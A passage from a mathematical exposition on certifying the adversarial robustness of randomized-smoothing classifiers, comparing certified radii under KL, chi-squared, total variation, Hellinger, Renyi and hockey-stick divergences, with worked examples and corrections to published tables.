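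At the optimum, λ is the rate at which the worst-case average falls as the ball grows. The coin has λ = 0.8 at ε = 0.25, so increasing ε to 0.26 should lower the worst-case average by about 0.008, and it does fall from 0.2 to 0.192. For χ², inputs that score below κ become more common. This interpretation of κ depends on how f is written, because adding a multiple of r − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged (see the background section) but moves κ by the same multiple of λ.

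Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve for λ by hand and are left with one unknown. Their formula covers a whole family of divergences and is written for losses, where high values are bad. Translated into scores and the χ² convention used here, it is

minimum = the largest value over η of η − √(1 + ε) · √E[max(η − φ, 0)²].

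Scores above η do not affect the square root. Duchi and Namkoong conclude that guarding against a shifted distribution amounts to controlling the tail of bad outcomes under the original distribution. For the coin at ε = 0.25, the best η is 2.2, which is above both scores, so both heads and tails contribute. As ε grows, η falls and the bound depends on a smaller set of low-scoring inputs.

### Several divergences at once

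We can also confine the adversary to several divergence balls at once, as in the last section. Each further constraint E[fᵢ(r)] ≤ εᵢ brings one more multiplier, and the derivation otherwise goes through unchanged:

maximise κ − Σλᵢεᵢ − E[(Σλᵢfᵢ)*(κ − φ)] over κ and all λᵢ ≥ 0.

Strong duality survives because r = 1 has zero divergence of every kind.

How much an extra divergence helps depends on the score. With only two outcomes, r has one degree of freedom, so each divergence just sets a floor on the probability of heads, and the highest floor determines the result. If we add a total variation limit of 0.15 to the coin problem, the probability of heads must be at least 0.65. This replaces the χ² floor of 0.6 and raises the worst average from 0.2 to 0.3. We could get the same result by solving the two problems separately and keeping the better bound. A joint solution can beat both separate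 ones only when the score takes three or more values.

### When only the vote probabilities matter

For votes, the minimum over the ball depends only on the vote probabilities. The dual extends this to any score, because the classifier enters g only through E[(λf)*(κ − φ)], which is determined by the distribution of scores under ρ. Two networks with the same score distribution therefore get the same certificate, even if they differ in every other way.

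For votes, φ is +1 with probability pA, −1 with probability pB and 0 otherwise. The average has three terms, and the whole problem becomes

maximise κ − λε − pA(λf)*(κ − 1) − pB(λf)*(κ + 1) − (1 − pA − pB)(λf)*(κ) over λ ≥ 0 and κ.

This is the information-limited certificate, a name Xie and colleagues credit to Dvijotham and colleagues. Neither the number of pixels nor the size of the network appears in it, so solving it takes no longer for ImageNet than for the coin.

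In practice we have only a lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB, but we can safely use them in the formula. The conjugate (λf)*(u) never decreases as u increases, because v cannot be negative. Moving probability from a score of 0 to +1, or from −1 to 0, therefore never lowers g, so the true probabilities give a value of g at least as high as the bounds do.

The earlier example with votes of 60%, 25% and 15% shows how much the middle score increases the certified radius. Against the runner-up, φ has a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.7275. The χ² minimum reaches zero at ε = 0.168, which gives a certified radius of 0.39σ for Gaussian noise. The cruder specification from the last section has no middle score, so the mean is 0.2, the variance is 0.96, and the radius is only 0.20σ.

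There is another route to certificates from vote probabilities, in which the perturbation is fixed and the classifier is the unknown. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) looks for the lowest vote share at x + δ among all classifiers, including randomised ones, that have the observed share at x. The only constraint is on that share, so there is one multiplier λ, and the pointwise minimisation leaves

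maximise λpA − E[max(λ − r, 0)],

where r is now the known likelihood ratio of the shifted noise. This method needs no divergence ball and loses nothing by using one, but someone has to find the worst δ for each kind of noise. For noise that looks the same in every direction this is easy. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) points out that one then has to test only a single direction for each ℓ2 radius.

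The two approaches also use extra information differently. When the classifier is the unknown, each new measurement becomes a constraint with its own multiplier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, for example, adds a constraint for the vote share under another noise distribution. In the divergence-ball dual, φ remains in the formula, so we can use everything we know about the scores without adding unknowns.

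### Using the scores themselves

Most classifiers produce a confidence score for each class before they choose one. We can define φ(z) as the score of class c minus the score of a rival, where the scores are positive and add up to 1, so φ(z) lies between −1 and 1. The theorem doesn't require φ to have only three values, so the same g applies, and the average is now over the whole distribution of score differences. The resulting full-information certificate still treats the classifier as a black box, but it requires access to the classifier's scores as well as its answers.

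The χ² case has a simple form. Write μ for the mean of φ under ρ and V for its variance. Because r averages to 1, E[rφ] = μ + E[(r − 1)(φ − μ)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at least −√(E[(r − 1)²] · V), so

E[rφ] ≥ μ − √(εV).

In the dual, this is the value of g at κ = μ and λ = ½√(V/ε) if we ignore the cut-off at zero. It is always a valid lower bound, and it is exact as long as no score exceeds μ by more than √(V/ε). If a score does, the r that attains this value would be negative somewhere, and the full dual gives a tighter bound.

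The bound reaches zero at ε = μ²/V. With the conversion from the last section, the certified radius for Gaussian noise is σ√ln(1 + μ²/V). For a mean of 0.6, the radius is 0.668σ when the variance is 0.64 and 1.517σ when it is 0.04. A variance of 0.64 is the largest possible for scores between −1 and 1 with this mean, and it occurs only when every score is +1 or −1, as in a vote with pA = 0.8.

For every f-divergence, the conjugate is convex, so replacing each intermediate score with a mixture of +1 and −1 that has the same mean can only lower g. Votes, which are always +1 or −1, are therefore the worst case among all scores with a given mean, and someone who records only the mean has to assume that case.

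*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives an extreme example in which the winning class scores 0.55 at every noisy input. No perturbation can change the average score, so the radius is infinite. A method that uses only the average cannot rule out a classifier that scores 1.0 on one side of a plane and 0.0 on the other, with 55% of the noise on the winning side. That classifier would lose its majority after a shift of 0.126σ.

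The gain from using the variance can also outweigh the looseness of the χ² ball, which is larger than the set of shifted Gaussians. With Gaussian noise and a mean of 0.6, the largest radius provable from the mean alone is 0.842σ. If the variance is also known to be 0.04, the χ² ball certifies almost twice that radius.

With scores, we have to test every rival class, not only the runner-up as we did with votes. Suppose classes A, B and C score 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on 85% of the noisy inputs, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the other 15%. Their averages are 0.695, 0.185 and 0.12, so B is the runner-up. But B never scores higher than A on any noisy input, so no distribution in the ball can put it ahead. C can overtake A if the adversary makes the rarer inputs common enough, and the χ² radius against C is 0.88σ.

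### Averaged scores define a different classifier

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) separates the hard expectation, which averages the base classifier's decisions, from the soft expectation, which averages its scores. According to the paper, earlier work used one or the other without explaining the difference. The difference matters because the two can return different classes for the same input. Suppose class A scores 0.55 against 0.45 for class B on 60% of the noisy copies of an input, and 0.25 against 0.75 on the rest. A wins under the hard expectation, 0.60 to 0.40, but B wins under the soft expectation, 0.57 to 0.43.

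A soft certificate therefore applies only to the classifier that returns the class with the highest average score. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) states this explicitly for its own certificate, which is based on the mean and variance of the scores. The soft radius does not certify a classifier that decides by vote, even if that radius is larger and both classifiers choose the same class at the input.

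The comparison between 1.517σ and 0.668σ holds the mean fixed at 0.6, but switching from votes to scores usually changes the mean too, so these figures do not show that soft scores are better for a particular network. Suppose a network picks the right class on 95% of the noisy inputs with a lead of 0.05, and is badly wrong on the rest with a lead of −0.9. Its average lead is 0.0025, so it gets almost no certified radius from its scores, although its votes give a large one. Multiplying the network's raw outputs by an increasingly large constant before converting them to scores gradually turns the soft classifier into the vote. This gives a range of options between the two, and which is best depends on the network.

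### The same dual in distributionally robust optimisation

Operations researchers studied this problem long before anyone certified a neural network. In distributionally robust optimisation, a planner chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes some very implausible ones, so later researchers used balls around a reference distribution, including f-divergence balls.

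The search for the worst distribution is the inner half of the planner's problem, and Kuhn and colleagues call it "nature's subproblem". Certification is the special case in which the loss is −φ and the network is already fixed, so there is no decision to make. Kuhn and colleagues' dual becomes the one above if we reverse the signs of the loss and κ.

Results from that field therefore apply here. One set it studies contains every r that stays below a fixed cap U. The worst distribution then puts all its probability on the lowest-scoring fraction 1/U of the inputs, and the worst-case average is the average score within that fraction. For Laplace noise of scale b and an ℓ1 shift of size R, the cap is the factor exp(R/b) from the last section. For a vote with pA = 0.8, the lowest-scoring 40% of the noisy inputs contains equal numbers of both classes, so the certificate holds until exp(R/b) =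 2.5, or R = 0.916b. This matches the Laplace radius listed by Yang and colleagues, −b ln(2(1 − pA)).

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that when the ball is very small and f is smooth, the worst-case average changes by about √(2εV/f″(1)), where V is the variance of the score. If we set ε to the divergence of a Gaussian shift of s standard deviations, KL, χ² and squared Hellinger all give the same fall in the average score, s√V, so the choice between them matters only for larger perturbations. Under total variation, the fall depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores, not on the variance. A few extreme values can therefore badly weaken the total variation certificate of a score that is nearly always close to its mean, even though its χ² certificate is good.

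Duchi and Namkoong apply the dual to training. Their reference distribution is the one that generated the data, and the ball around it represents groups or conditions that are rare in the training set but may be common later. Training against the worst case means choosing the model that minimises the maximum expected loss over the ball. The dual turns the inner maximisation into a minimisation, so for convex losses training becomes a single convex problem. In their experiments, the resulting models did better on hard or rare cases, usually with a moderate drop in average performance.

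The two uses share the same mathematics, but certification has stronger evidence behind it. Duchi and Namkoong have to estimate their reference distribution from data, and they call the right choice of f and radius an important open question. They suggest splitting the data into dissimilar groups and checking which choice works well across them. Someone certifying a smoothed classifier knows ρ exactly, because they added the noise, and can calculate ε from the largest perturbation the certificate has to cover.

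## Exact radii under five divergences

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and we know pA and pB exactly, so there is no sampling error. For votes, the dual then gives a closed condition under KL, χ², total variation, squared Hellinger and Rényi divergence, and we can compare the certified radii by calculation alone. When the winner of a two-class vote has 99% of the votes, the largest of the five radii is 45% bigger than the smallest. All five are smaller than the exact radius of 2.326σ, which comes from Cohen and colleagues' formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

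### Solving the dual for KL

According to Xie and colleagues, Dvijotham and colleagues proved a certificate for the Rényi divergence and treated KL as a special case. Xie and colleagues solved the KL problem directly, starting from the conjugate. For f(v) = v ln v, the expression uv − λv ln v is largest at v = exp(u/λ − 1), where it equals λv. So

(λf)*(u) = λ exp(u/λ − 1),

and the quantity to maximise over λ > 0 and κ is

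κ − λε − λ[pA exp((κ − 1)/λ − 1) + pB exp((κ + 1)/λ − 1) + (1 − pA − pB) exp(κ/λ − 1)].

We only need to know whether the maximum is negative, so we can divide by λ. Substituting y = κ/λ and z = 1/λ leaves

y − ε − exp(y − 1) · [pA exp(−z) + pB exp(z) + 1 − pA − pB].

Now z appears only inside the bracket, and we want the bracket as small as possible. Its derivative is zero when pA exp(−z) = pB exp(z), which gives z = ln√(pA/pB). The first two terms are then both √(pA·pB), and the bracket becomes

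T = 1 − pA − pB + 2√(pA·pB) = 1 − (√pA − √pB)².

The best y is 1 − ln T, and what remains is −ln T − ε. The prediction therefore passes the KL test exactly when

ε ≤ −ln(1 − (√pA − √pB)²).

Dividing by λ gives a simple formula for the value of ε at which the worst-case average reaches zero, although the average itself has no comparably simple formula.

For pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, z is 2.298 and T is 0.199, so ε can be as large as 1.614. The Gaussian conversion σ√(2ε) gives a radius of 1.797σ. The adversary's distribution has likelihood ratio exp(−zφ)/T. It makes votes for A about half as common and votes for B 50 times as common, so each class gets exactly half the votes.

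### The data-processing route

Li and colleagues derived their earlier Rényi bound from the smallest divergence at which a different class could win the vote, without using a dual. Hayes later did the same for other divergences.

The vote shares closest to the original ones that allow a new winner have A and the runner-up B tied for first place. If they put a less popular class ahead of a more popular one when a tie would be enough, swapping the two or making them equal would reduce the divergence. We then find the exact shares with a Lagrange multiplier. A and B each get an average of pA and pB, the other classes keep their votes, and we divide everything by the new total. Only the kind of average depends on the divergence. It is arithmetic for total variation, geometric for KL and harmonic for χ², while for Hellinger we average the square roots and square the result. For the earlier votes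 of 60%, 25% and 15%, KL gives A and B √(0.6 × 0.25) = 0.387 each, and C keeps 0.15. Dividing by the total of 0.925 gives shares of 41.9%, 41.9% and 16.2%.

By the data-processing inequality, the votes around x and x + δ can differ by no more than the noisy inputs do. So if the divergence between the noisy inputs is smaller than the divergence between the votes around x and the nearest tie, the same class wins at both points. Xie and colleagues state the inequality for random transformations too, so the argument also covers randomized base classifiers.

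For votes, this route and the dual always give the same condition, because the minimum over the ball depends only on the vote shares. Hayes also puts the comparison inside a Lagrangian, but the optimal multiplier is infinite and the result is still the formula of Li and colleagues.

In the table of conditions, d = √pA − √pB and m = pA − pB. For the Rényi divergence, M is the average ((pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)).

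| Divergence | Largest ε that passes | Certified radius, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −ln(1 − d²) | σ√(−2 ln(1 − d²)) |
| χ² | m²/(pA + pB − m²) | σ√(−ln(1 − m²/(pA + pB))) |
| Total variation | m/2 | 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + m/4) |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − √(1 − d²/2) | 2σ√(−ln(1 − d²/2)) |
| Rényi, order α | −ln(1 − pA − pB + 2M) | σ√(−(2/α) ln(1 − pA − pB + 2M)) |

The χ² row is the mean-and-variance condition ε ≤ μ²/V from the last section, because the score has mean μ = m and variance V = pA + pB − m². For votes, the cut-off at zero has no effect at this value of ε.

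### A two-class vote of 99 to 1

With two classes, the only possible tie is a fair coin. For each divergence, we calculate how far a fair coin is from a coin with pA = 0.99, then find the Gaussian shift with the same divergence.

| Divergence | Fair coin's divergence from the vote | Certified radius | Share of exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.49 | 1.318σ | 57% |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.226 | 1.431σ | 61% |
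| KL | 1.614 | 1.797σ | 77% |
| χ² | 24.25 | 1.797σ | 77% |
| Rényi, α = 1.4 | 2.548 | 1.908σ | 82% |
| Exact | | 2.326σ | 100% |

Even the smallest of these radii is much larger than the one given by the original differential-privacy bound of Lecuyer and colleagues. That bound, in the form Hayes gives, certifies only 0.555σ for the same vote.

KL and χ² give the same radius here, and they do so for every two-class vote. Write p for pA. A fair coin has a likelihood ratio of 1/(2p) for A and 1/(2(1 − p)) for B. The KL divergence is the average of ln r under the fair coin, which is half the logarithm of the product of the two ratios:

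KL = ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).

The χ² divergence plus 1 is the average of r itself under the fair coin:

1 + χ² = ½(1/(2p) + 1/(2(1 − p))) = 1/(4p(1 − p)).

The two fractions combine this neatly because p and 1 − p add up to 1. A Gaussian shift of s standard deviations has a KL divergence of s²/2, and the logarithm of its χ² divergence plus 1 is s². So both tests end at s² = ln(1/(4p(1 − p))), and the common radius is

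R = σ√ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).

The coincidence depends on the noise as well as the number of classes. For Laplace noise of scale b and ℓ1 perturbations, the same 99-to-1 vote gives a radius of 2.535b under KL and 3.634b under χ². Li and colleagues let α go to infinity in this case and get −b ln(1 − pA + pB), or 3.912b, which they report is the exact radius for two classes.

For Gaussian noise the best order is much lower. The KL and χ² tests are the Rényi tests for α = 1 (in the limit) and α = 2. For two classes they give the same radius, and the largest radius comes from an order between them. At pA = 0.99, the radius is 1.847σ for α = 1.1 and 1.908σ for α = 1.4, but only 1.542σ for α = 3. Every order gives a valid certificate, so we can use the best one. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* builds this into its "maximal relative Rényi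 divergence", the largest value over all orders of the Rényi divergence divided by α. For Gaussian noise this ratio is s²/2 at every order.

Choosing the Rényi order matters more as the vote becomes more one-sided. At pA = 0.9999, the best Rényi radius is 3.141σ, or 84% of the exact 3.719σ, while the KL and χ² radii, both 2.797σ, have fallen to 75% of the exact value.

### Closer votes

Total variation came last at pA = 0.99. At pA = 0.6 it comes first.

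| Divergence | pA = 0.6 | pA = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2513σ | 1.049σ |
| Rényi, best α | 0.2022σ | 1.032σ |
| KL and χ² | 0.2020σ | 1.011σ |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.2015σ | 0.945σ |
| Exact | 0.2533σ | 1.282σ |

As pA rises, the other four divergences keep their order, but total variation starts to give a smaller radius than Rényi at about 0.91, than KL and χ² at about 0.92, and than Hellinger at about 0.97. All five certificates are valid for the same votes, so we can calculate every radius and keep the largest. In practice, this is the total variation radius when pA is below about 0.91 and the Rényi radius above that.

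At pA = 0.6 the smooth divergences give nearly the same radius, which fits the earlier result that they agree for very small balls. As the vote approaches an even split, their radii all approach σ(2pA − 1), about 80% of the exact radius. The total variation radius is almost equal to the exact radius near an even split.

The loss comes from differences between the noisy inputs that do not affect the votes. Suppose the base classifier returns A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, and x lies 2.326σ from the boundary on A's side. A gets 99% of the votes at x, and a shift of 2.326σ straight toward the boundary produces a tie. The KL divergence between the noisy inputs before and after this shift is 2.706, but the divergence between the vote distributions is only 1.614. The KL test compares the input divergence with 1.614, so it fails for shifts longer than 1.797σ, even though a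 shift of 1.797σ toward the boundary leaves A with 70% of the votes.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. For two Gaussians of equal width, the region with the largest difference has a flat boundary halfway between their centres. When pA = 0.6, the classifier's boundary is 0.253σ from x and the halfway point of the critical shift is 0.127σ from x. These are close together, so the votes change by 0.100 out of a possible 0.101. When pA = 0.99, they are farther apart, at 2.326σ and 1.163σ, and the votes change by 0.49 out of a possible 0.755.

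The total variation radius also has an upper limit of 2σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or 1.349σ, even if A gets every vote, because m cannot exceed 1. The Hellinger radius is at most 1.665σ for a similar reason. The KL, χ² and Rényi radii have no upper limit, and neither does the exact radius.

### Hayes's table and ranking

Hayes's table gives similar vote bounds and Gaussian conversions for KL, squared Hellinger, χ², total variation and the Bhattacharyya distance, and Hayes ranks the resulting radii for two classes. The KL vote bound in the table, −ln(2√(pA·pB) + 1 − pA − pB), is the one we derived from the dual. As noted earlier, the Gaussian entry next to it is missing a factor of ½, which makes the KL radius at pA = 0.99 1.271σ instead of 1.797σ. Restoring the ½ changes two of the six claims.

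| Hayes's claim, two classes | With the ½ restored |
|---|---|
| Rényi is larger than χ² | Still true |
| χ² is larger than KL | They are equal |
| χ² is larger than Hellinger | Still true |
| Bhattacharyya equals Hellinger | Still true |
| Hellinger is larger than KL for pA below 0.998 | KL is larger for every pA above 1/2 |
| KL is larger than the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues | Still true, by a wider margin |

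The reversal in the fifth row follows from the formulas. The squared KL radius is −2σ² ln(1 − d²). The squared Hellinger radius is −4σ² ln(1 − d²/2), which equals −2σ² ln(1 − d² + d⁴/4). The extra d⁴/4 makes the Hellinger radius smaller whenever pA and pB differ, and the comparison does not assume two classes. The fourth row also holds for any votes, because the Bhattacharyya distance is −ln(1 − H), where H is the squared Hellinger divergence, so the two measures define the same balls.

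A second error in the table is more dangerous. The table gives the total variation radius as 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + m/2), but solving Hayes's own equation gives m/4 instead of m/2. With two classes, 1/2 + m/2 equals pA, so the printed radius is twice the exact one. At pA = 0.99 it would certify shifts of up to 4.653σ, but at that shift the classifier with the flat boundary gives A only 1% of the votes. This is probably a misprint, since Hayes describes the total variation radius as close to the exact one near pA = 1/2 and weaker for more confident votes, which is true only of the correct formula. Xie and colleagues also misprint the total variation between two Gaussians, omitting a 2 in the denominator, but their version overstates the divergence, and they use the correct formula in the proof that needs it.

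Hayes concludes that the Rényi divergence certifies ℓ2 perturbations better than other common f-divergences. The ranking supports this only for the divergences it includes. It omits total variation, which gives a larger radius than the Rényi divergence for any two-class vote with pA between 1/2 and about 0.91.

The proof of the ranking also covers only two classes, and the order can change when other classes get votes. Write w for their combined share, and A, G and H for the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of pA and pB. The squared KL radius is −σ² ln((w + 2G)²) and the squared χ² radius is −σ² ln(w + 2H). Some algebra gives

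(w + 2G)² = w + 2H − (2w/A)(A − G)².

So KL gives the larger radius whenever w is positive and pA and pB differ. With votes of 60%, 25% and 15%, the gain is tiny, 0.396σ against 0.394σ. It is much bigger when the votes that don't go to the winner are scattered over many classes. Suppose A gets 70% and no other class gets more than 1%, which could easily happen with ImageNet's thousand classes. The KL radius is then 1.251σ and the χ² radius only 1.054σ. Hellinger gives 1.125σ, so Hayes's third claim fails here too. The best Rényi order is just above 1, and its radius exceeds the KL radius by less than 0.001σ. The exact radius is 1.425σ.

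## Why hockey-stick divergences lose nothing

The five divergences in the last section all gave certified radii smaller than the exact one. One of them, total variation, is the hockey-stick divergence with its threshold γ fixed at 1. If we choose γ based on the votes, the hockey-stick divergence gives the exact radius for Gaussian noise.

### A bound for every threshold

Let B be the set of noisy inputs that the base classifier assigns to the rival class, so that P_ρ[B] = pB. Write H_γ for the hockey-stick divergence E[max(r − γ, 0)], where E is again an average under ρ. For γ below 1 we keep the constant 1 − γ that the background section subtracted. The rival's share after the perturbation is the average of r over B, counting inputs outside B as zero. Splitting r into γ and r − γ gives, for any γ ≥ 0,

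P_ν[B] = γ·pB + E[(r − γ)·1_B] ≤ γ·pB + H_γ,

where 1_B is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. The inequality holds because r − γ is never larger than max(r − γ, 0), and extending the average from B to all noisy inputs only adds terms that are zero or positive. The classifier enters only through pB.

As γ grows, the first term rises and the second falls, so the best γ is a compromise. For a rival with 1% of the votes and a Gaussian shift of 2.326σ, the bound is:

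| γ | γ·pB | H_γ | Bound on the rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total variation) | 0.010 | 0.755 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.522 | 0.572 |
| 14.97 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.691 |

We can find the best γ in general from the slope of H_γ. A small increase in γ lowers max(r − γ, 0) by the same amount wherever r exceeds γ, so the slope is −P_ρ[r > γ], and the bound is smallest when P_ρ[r > γ] = pB.

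For Gaussian noise, as in the earlier calculation of the ball's size, r exceeds γ exactly when t, the position along δ, exceeds some cut-off c. Under ρ this has probability Φ(−c), which equals pB when c = −Φ⁻¹(pB). The divergence is then

H_γ = P_ν[t > c] − γ·P_ρ[t > c] = P_ν[t > c] − γ·pB.

Adding γ·pB back leaves only P_ν[t > c]. Since t has mean s = ‖δ‖₂/σ under ν, the rival's share is at most

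Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s).

In the table's example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the bound is Φ(0), or one half.

The same argument limits how much the winner can lose. The noisy inputs that do not go to A have probability 1 − pA, which can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) + s), so A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s). A is still level with the rival or ahead of it as long as this is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s), or

‖δ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

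This is the radius of Cohen and colleagues. For votes of 60%, 25% and 15% it is 0.464σ, compared with 0.396σ under KL.

With three or more classes, the two bounds generally use different thresholds, about 1.01 for A and 1.23 for the rival in this example. In the dual for several divergences, the constraints at these two thresholds each have a multiplier of 1 and all the others have 0. With two classes, the thresholds coincide and one constraint is enough. So an exact certificate for a particular vote never needs more than two hockey-stick divergences, although which two depends on the vote.

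### The Neyman–Pearson lemma and the worst classifier

So far we have only an upper bound on the rival's share. To show that the bound can't be lowered, we need a classifier that reaches it. The bound becomes an equality when B contains every noisy input with r above γ and none with r below γ.

Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933. Suppose someone has to decide whether a single noisy input came from ρ or from ν, and answers "ν" whenever it falls in a chosen region B. Their false positive rate is P_ρ[B], and they detect ν with probability P_ν[B]. By the lemma, among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that answers "ν" when r is above a threshold is the most likely to detect ν. If many inputs lie exactly at the threshold, the test may have to choose at random among them to get the right rate. For a certificate, B is the rival's region,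 so the false positive rate is the rival's share of the original vote and the detection probability is its share after the perturbation.

For Gaussian noise, the region where r exceeds γ is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. With more than two classes, the worst base classifier has two parallel boundaries. It returns A where t is below Φ⁻¹(pA), the rival where t is above −Φ⁻¹(pB), and other classes in between. This classifier reaches both limits at once, and any shift along δ beyond the certified radius puts the rival ahead. No larger radius can therefore be certified from pA and pB alone.

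The certificate is exact given only the votes, so the certified radius can be smaller than the distance at which a particular network's prediction changes. Suppose a classifier divides the input space into very thin stripes, and returns B in 1% of each stripe's width and A in the rest. The votes are 99 to 1 around every input, so no perturbation changes the prediction. The certified radius is still 2.326σ, because the half-space gives the same votes at the certified input.

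### Why smooth divergences fall short

Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, show what is special about the hockey-stick family. They start with an inequality that holds for every f-divergence. With p = P_ρ[B] and q = P_ν[B],

(1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + p·f(q/p) ≤ D_f(ν‖ρ).

The left side is the divergence between the two votes, so this is the data-processing inequality for a vote between B and everything else. It replaces r with its averages inside and outside B. This averaging loses nothing only if f is a straight line over the values that r takes in each region. Under Gaussian noise, r takes every positive value, so f must consist of two straight pieces that meet at γ. Up to scaling and the usual multiple of r − 1, f is therefore the hockey-stick function.

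For example, in the 99-to-1 vote, r averages 50 on the rival's side of the boundary and 0.505 on A's side after the critical shift. With γ = 15, the hockey-stick divergence between the votes is 0.01 × (50 − 15) = 0.35, the same as between the noisy inputs. The KL divergence, by contrast, is 40% lower between the votes than between the inputs.

Mullhaupt and Peng also give a geometric version, which plots the highest possible P_ν[B] against P_ρ[B]. For each γ, the line with slope γ and vertical intercept H_γ touches this curve without crossing it. The curve and the full set of lines determine each other, so knowing every hockey-stick divergence between two distributions is equivalent to knowing how the best test performs at every false positive rate.

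Smooth divergences contain the same numbers, but blended together. If f has a second derivative f″, then

D_f(ν‖ρ) = ∫ f″(γ)·E[max(r − γ, 0)] dγ over γ > 1, plus ∫ f″(γ)·E[max(γ − r, 0)] dγ over γ < 1.

For χ², where f″ = 2, the integrals for the two coins from the background section are 0.2 and 0.05, which add up to the divergence of 0.25. A KL or χ² ball limits only this weighted total, so the adversary can use less of it at thresholds that do not affect the vote and all of it at the one that does. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) extends the integral to quantum states and connects it to the error rates of Neyman–Pearson tests on those states.

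### The same bound with the classifier as the unknown

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* derives the same bound without a divergence ball. It keeps the real shifted noise and searches for the worst classifier with the observed vote (see the section on the dual). If a(z) is the probability that a candidate classifier returns A at the noisy input z, the problem is to minimise E_ν[a] subject to E_ρ[a] = pA.

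We can relax the constraint to E_ρ[a] ≥ pA, because lowering a never increases the quantity we are minimising. The multiplier λ is then non-negative, and the Lagrangian is

E[r·a] + λ(pA − E[a]) = λ·pA − E[(λ − r)·a].

The pointwise minimum has a = 1 where r is below λ and a = 0 where r is above it, which for Gaussian noise is the half-space again. This gives the one-variable problem stated earlier:

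maximise λ·pA − E[max(λ − r, 0)] over λ ≥ 0.

The last term, which the paper calls a discrepancy, is a hockey-stick divergence in disguise. Since max(λ − r, 0) − max(r − λ, 0) = λ − r, and r averages 1,

E[max(λ − r, 0)] = λ − 1 + H_λ.

The quantity to maximise is therefore 1 − [λ(1 − pA) + H_λ]. The bracketed term is our first bound, applied to the inputs not classified as A, so the multiplier λ here is the threshold γ in that bound. At pA = 0.99 and λ = 15, H_λ is 0.35 and the formula gives 1 − [0.15 + 0.35] = 0.5, as before.

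A conference reviewer of *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* asked for much more discussion of its similarity to the f-divergence framework. The request was fair because the two methods do the same calculation for votes.

### When one shift is not the worst for every threshold

Both methods must cover a whole set of perturbations, which can cause a loss even when every hockey-stick divergence is used. For each γ, the ball must be large enough to include the allowed shift with the largest H_γ. If different shifts are worst at different values of γ, the intersection of the balls may contain a distribution that is more damaging than any allowed shift.

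In a small example, the input has two numbers, the first with noise uniform between −1 and 1 and the second with Gaussian noise with σ = 1. An adversary may move the first number by up to 0.6 or the second by up to 1, but not both. If the rival class has 15.5% of the votes, moving the first number can raise its share to at most 45.5% and moving the second to at most 49.4%, so a two-class prediction is safe. But the second move has the larger hockey-stick divergence at thresholds between 1 and about 1.32, and the first has the larger one above that. Balls large enough to allow for either move let the rival reach 50.4%, so the test fails even though the prediction is safe.

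The strong duality theorem in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* excludes such cases by requiring a single shift that is worst for every λ. The paper proves that such a shift exists for several kinds of noise. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations, any shift of maximum length is worst. For Laplace noise and ℓ1 perturbations, the worst shift puts the whole change into one coordinate. Both results also cover versions of the noise with more probability near the centre.

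### The feasibility objection

Yang and colleagues accept that the full hockey-stick family is exact but say that using it "is not feasible" in practice. They also argue that the easier divergences give radii that are too loose for any noise except Gaussian. As evidence, they show that their baseline, which uses the exact Laplace radius, did better than the Laplace results Dvijotham and colleagues had reported for networks trained in the same way.

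The loss is real, but its size depends on the divergence. In the last section's Laplace example, KL reached 65% of the exact radius and χ² reached 93%. The hockey-stick divergence certifies all of it, and for this noise the formula is short. With scale b and an ℓ1 shift of R in one coordinate, r exceeds γ when that coordinate of the noise exceeds (R + b ln γ)/2. The two tail probabilities are simple exponentials, and they combine to give

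H_γ = 1 − √(γ·exp(−R/b)) for γ between exp(−R/b) and exp(R/b).

Minimising γ·pB + H_γ over γ gives a bound that reaches one half at R = −b ln(2pB), the exact two-class radius. This takes no more work than the KL calculation.

Uniform noise on a box that extends w to either side is easier still, because r = 1 wherever the original and shifted boxes overlap. Total variation alone is therefore exact, and the ℓ1 radius is w(2pA − 1). A theorem by Yang and colleagues covers all three noises. If the coordinates are independent and each has a density proportional to exp(−g), with g convex and symmetric about zero, the exact two-class ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise in one coordinate stays below with probability pA. This reproduces the Gaussian and Laplace radii, and gives 0.98w for a 99-to-1 vote under uniform noise. In each case r never decreases along the shifted coordinate, so a half-space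 is again the worst classifier.

The objection has more force when a perturbation changes many coordinates at once. KL divergences add up across independent coordinates, but hockey-stick divergences do not. We have to find the distribution of ln r, which is a sum of independent terms, and then use

H_γ = E_ν[max(1 − γ/r, 0)].

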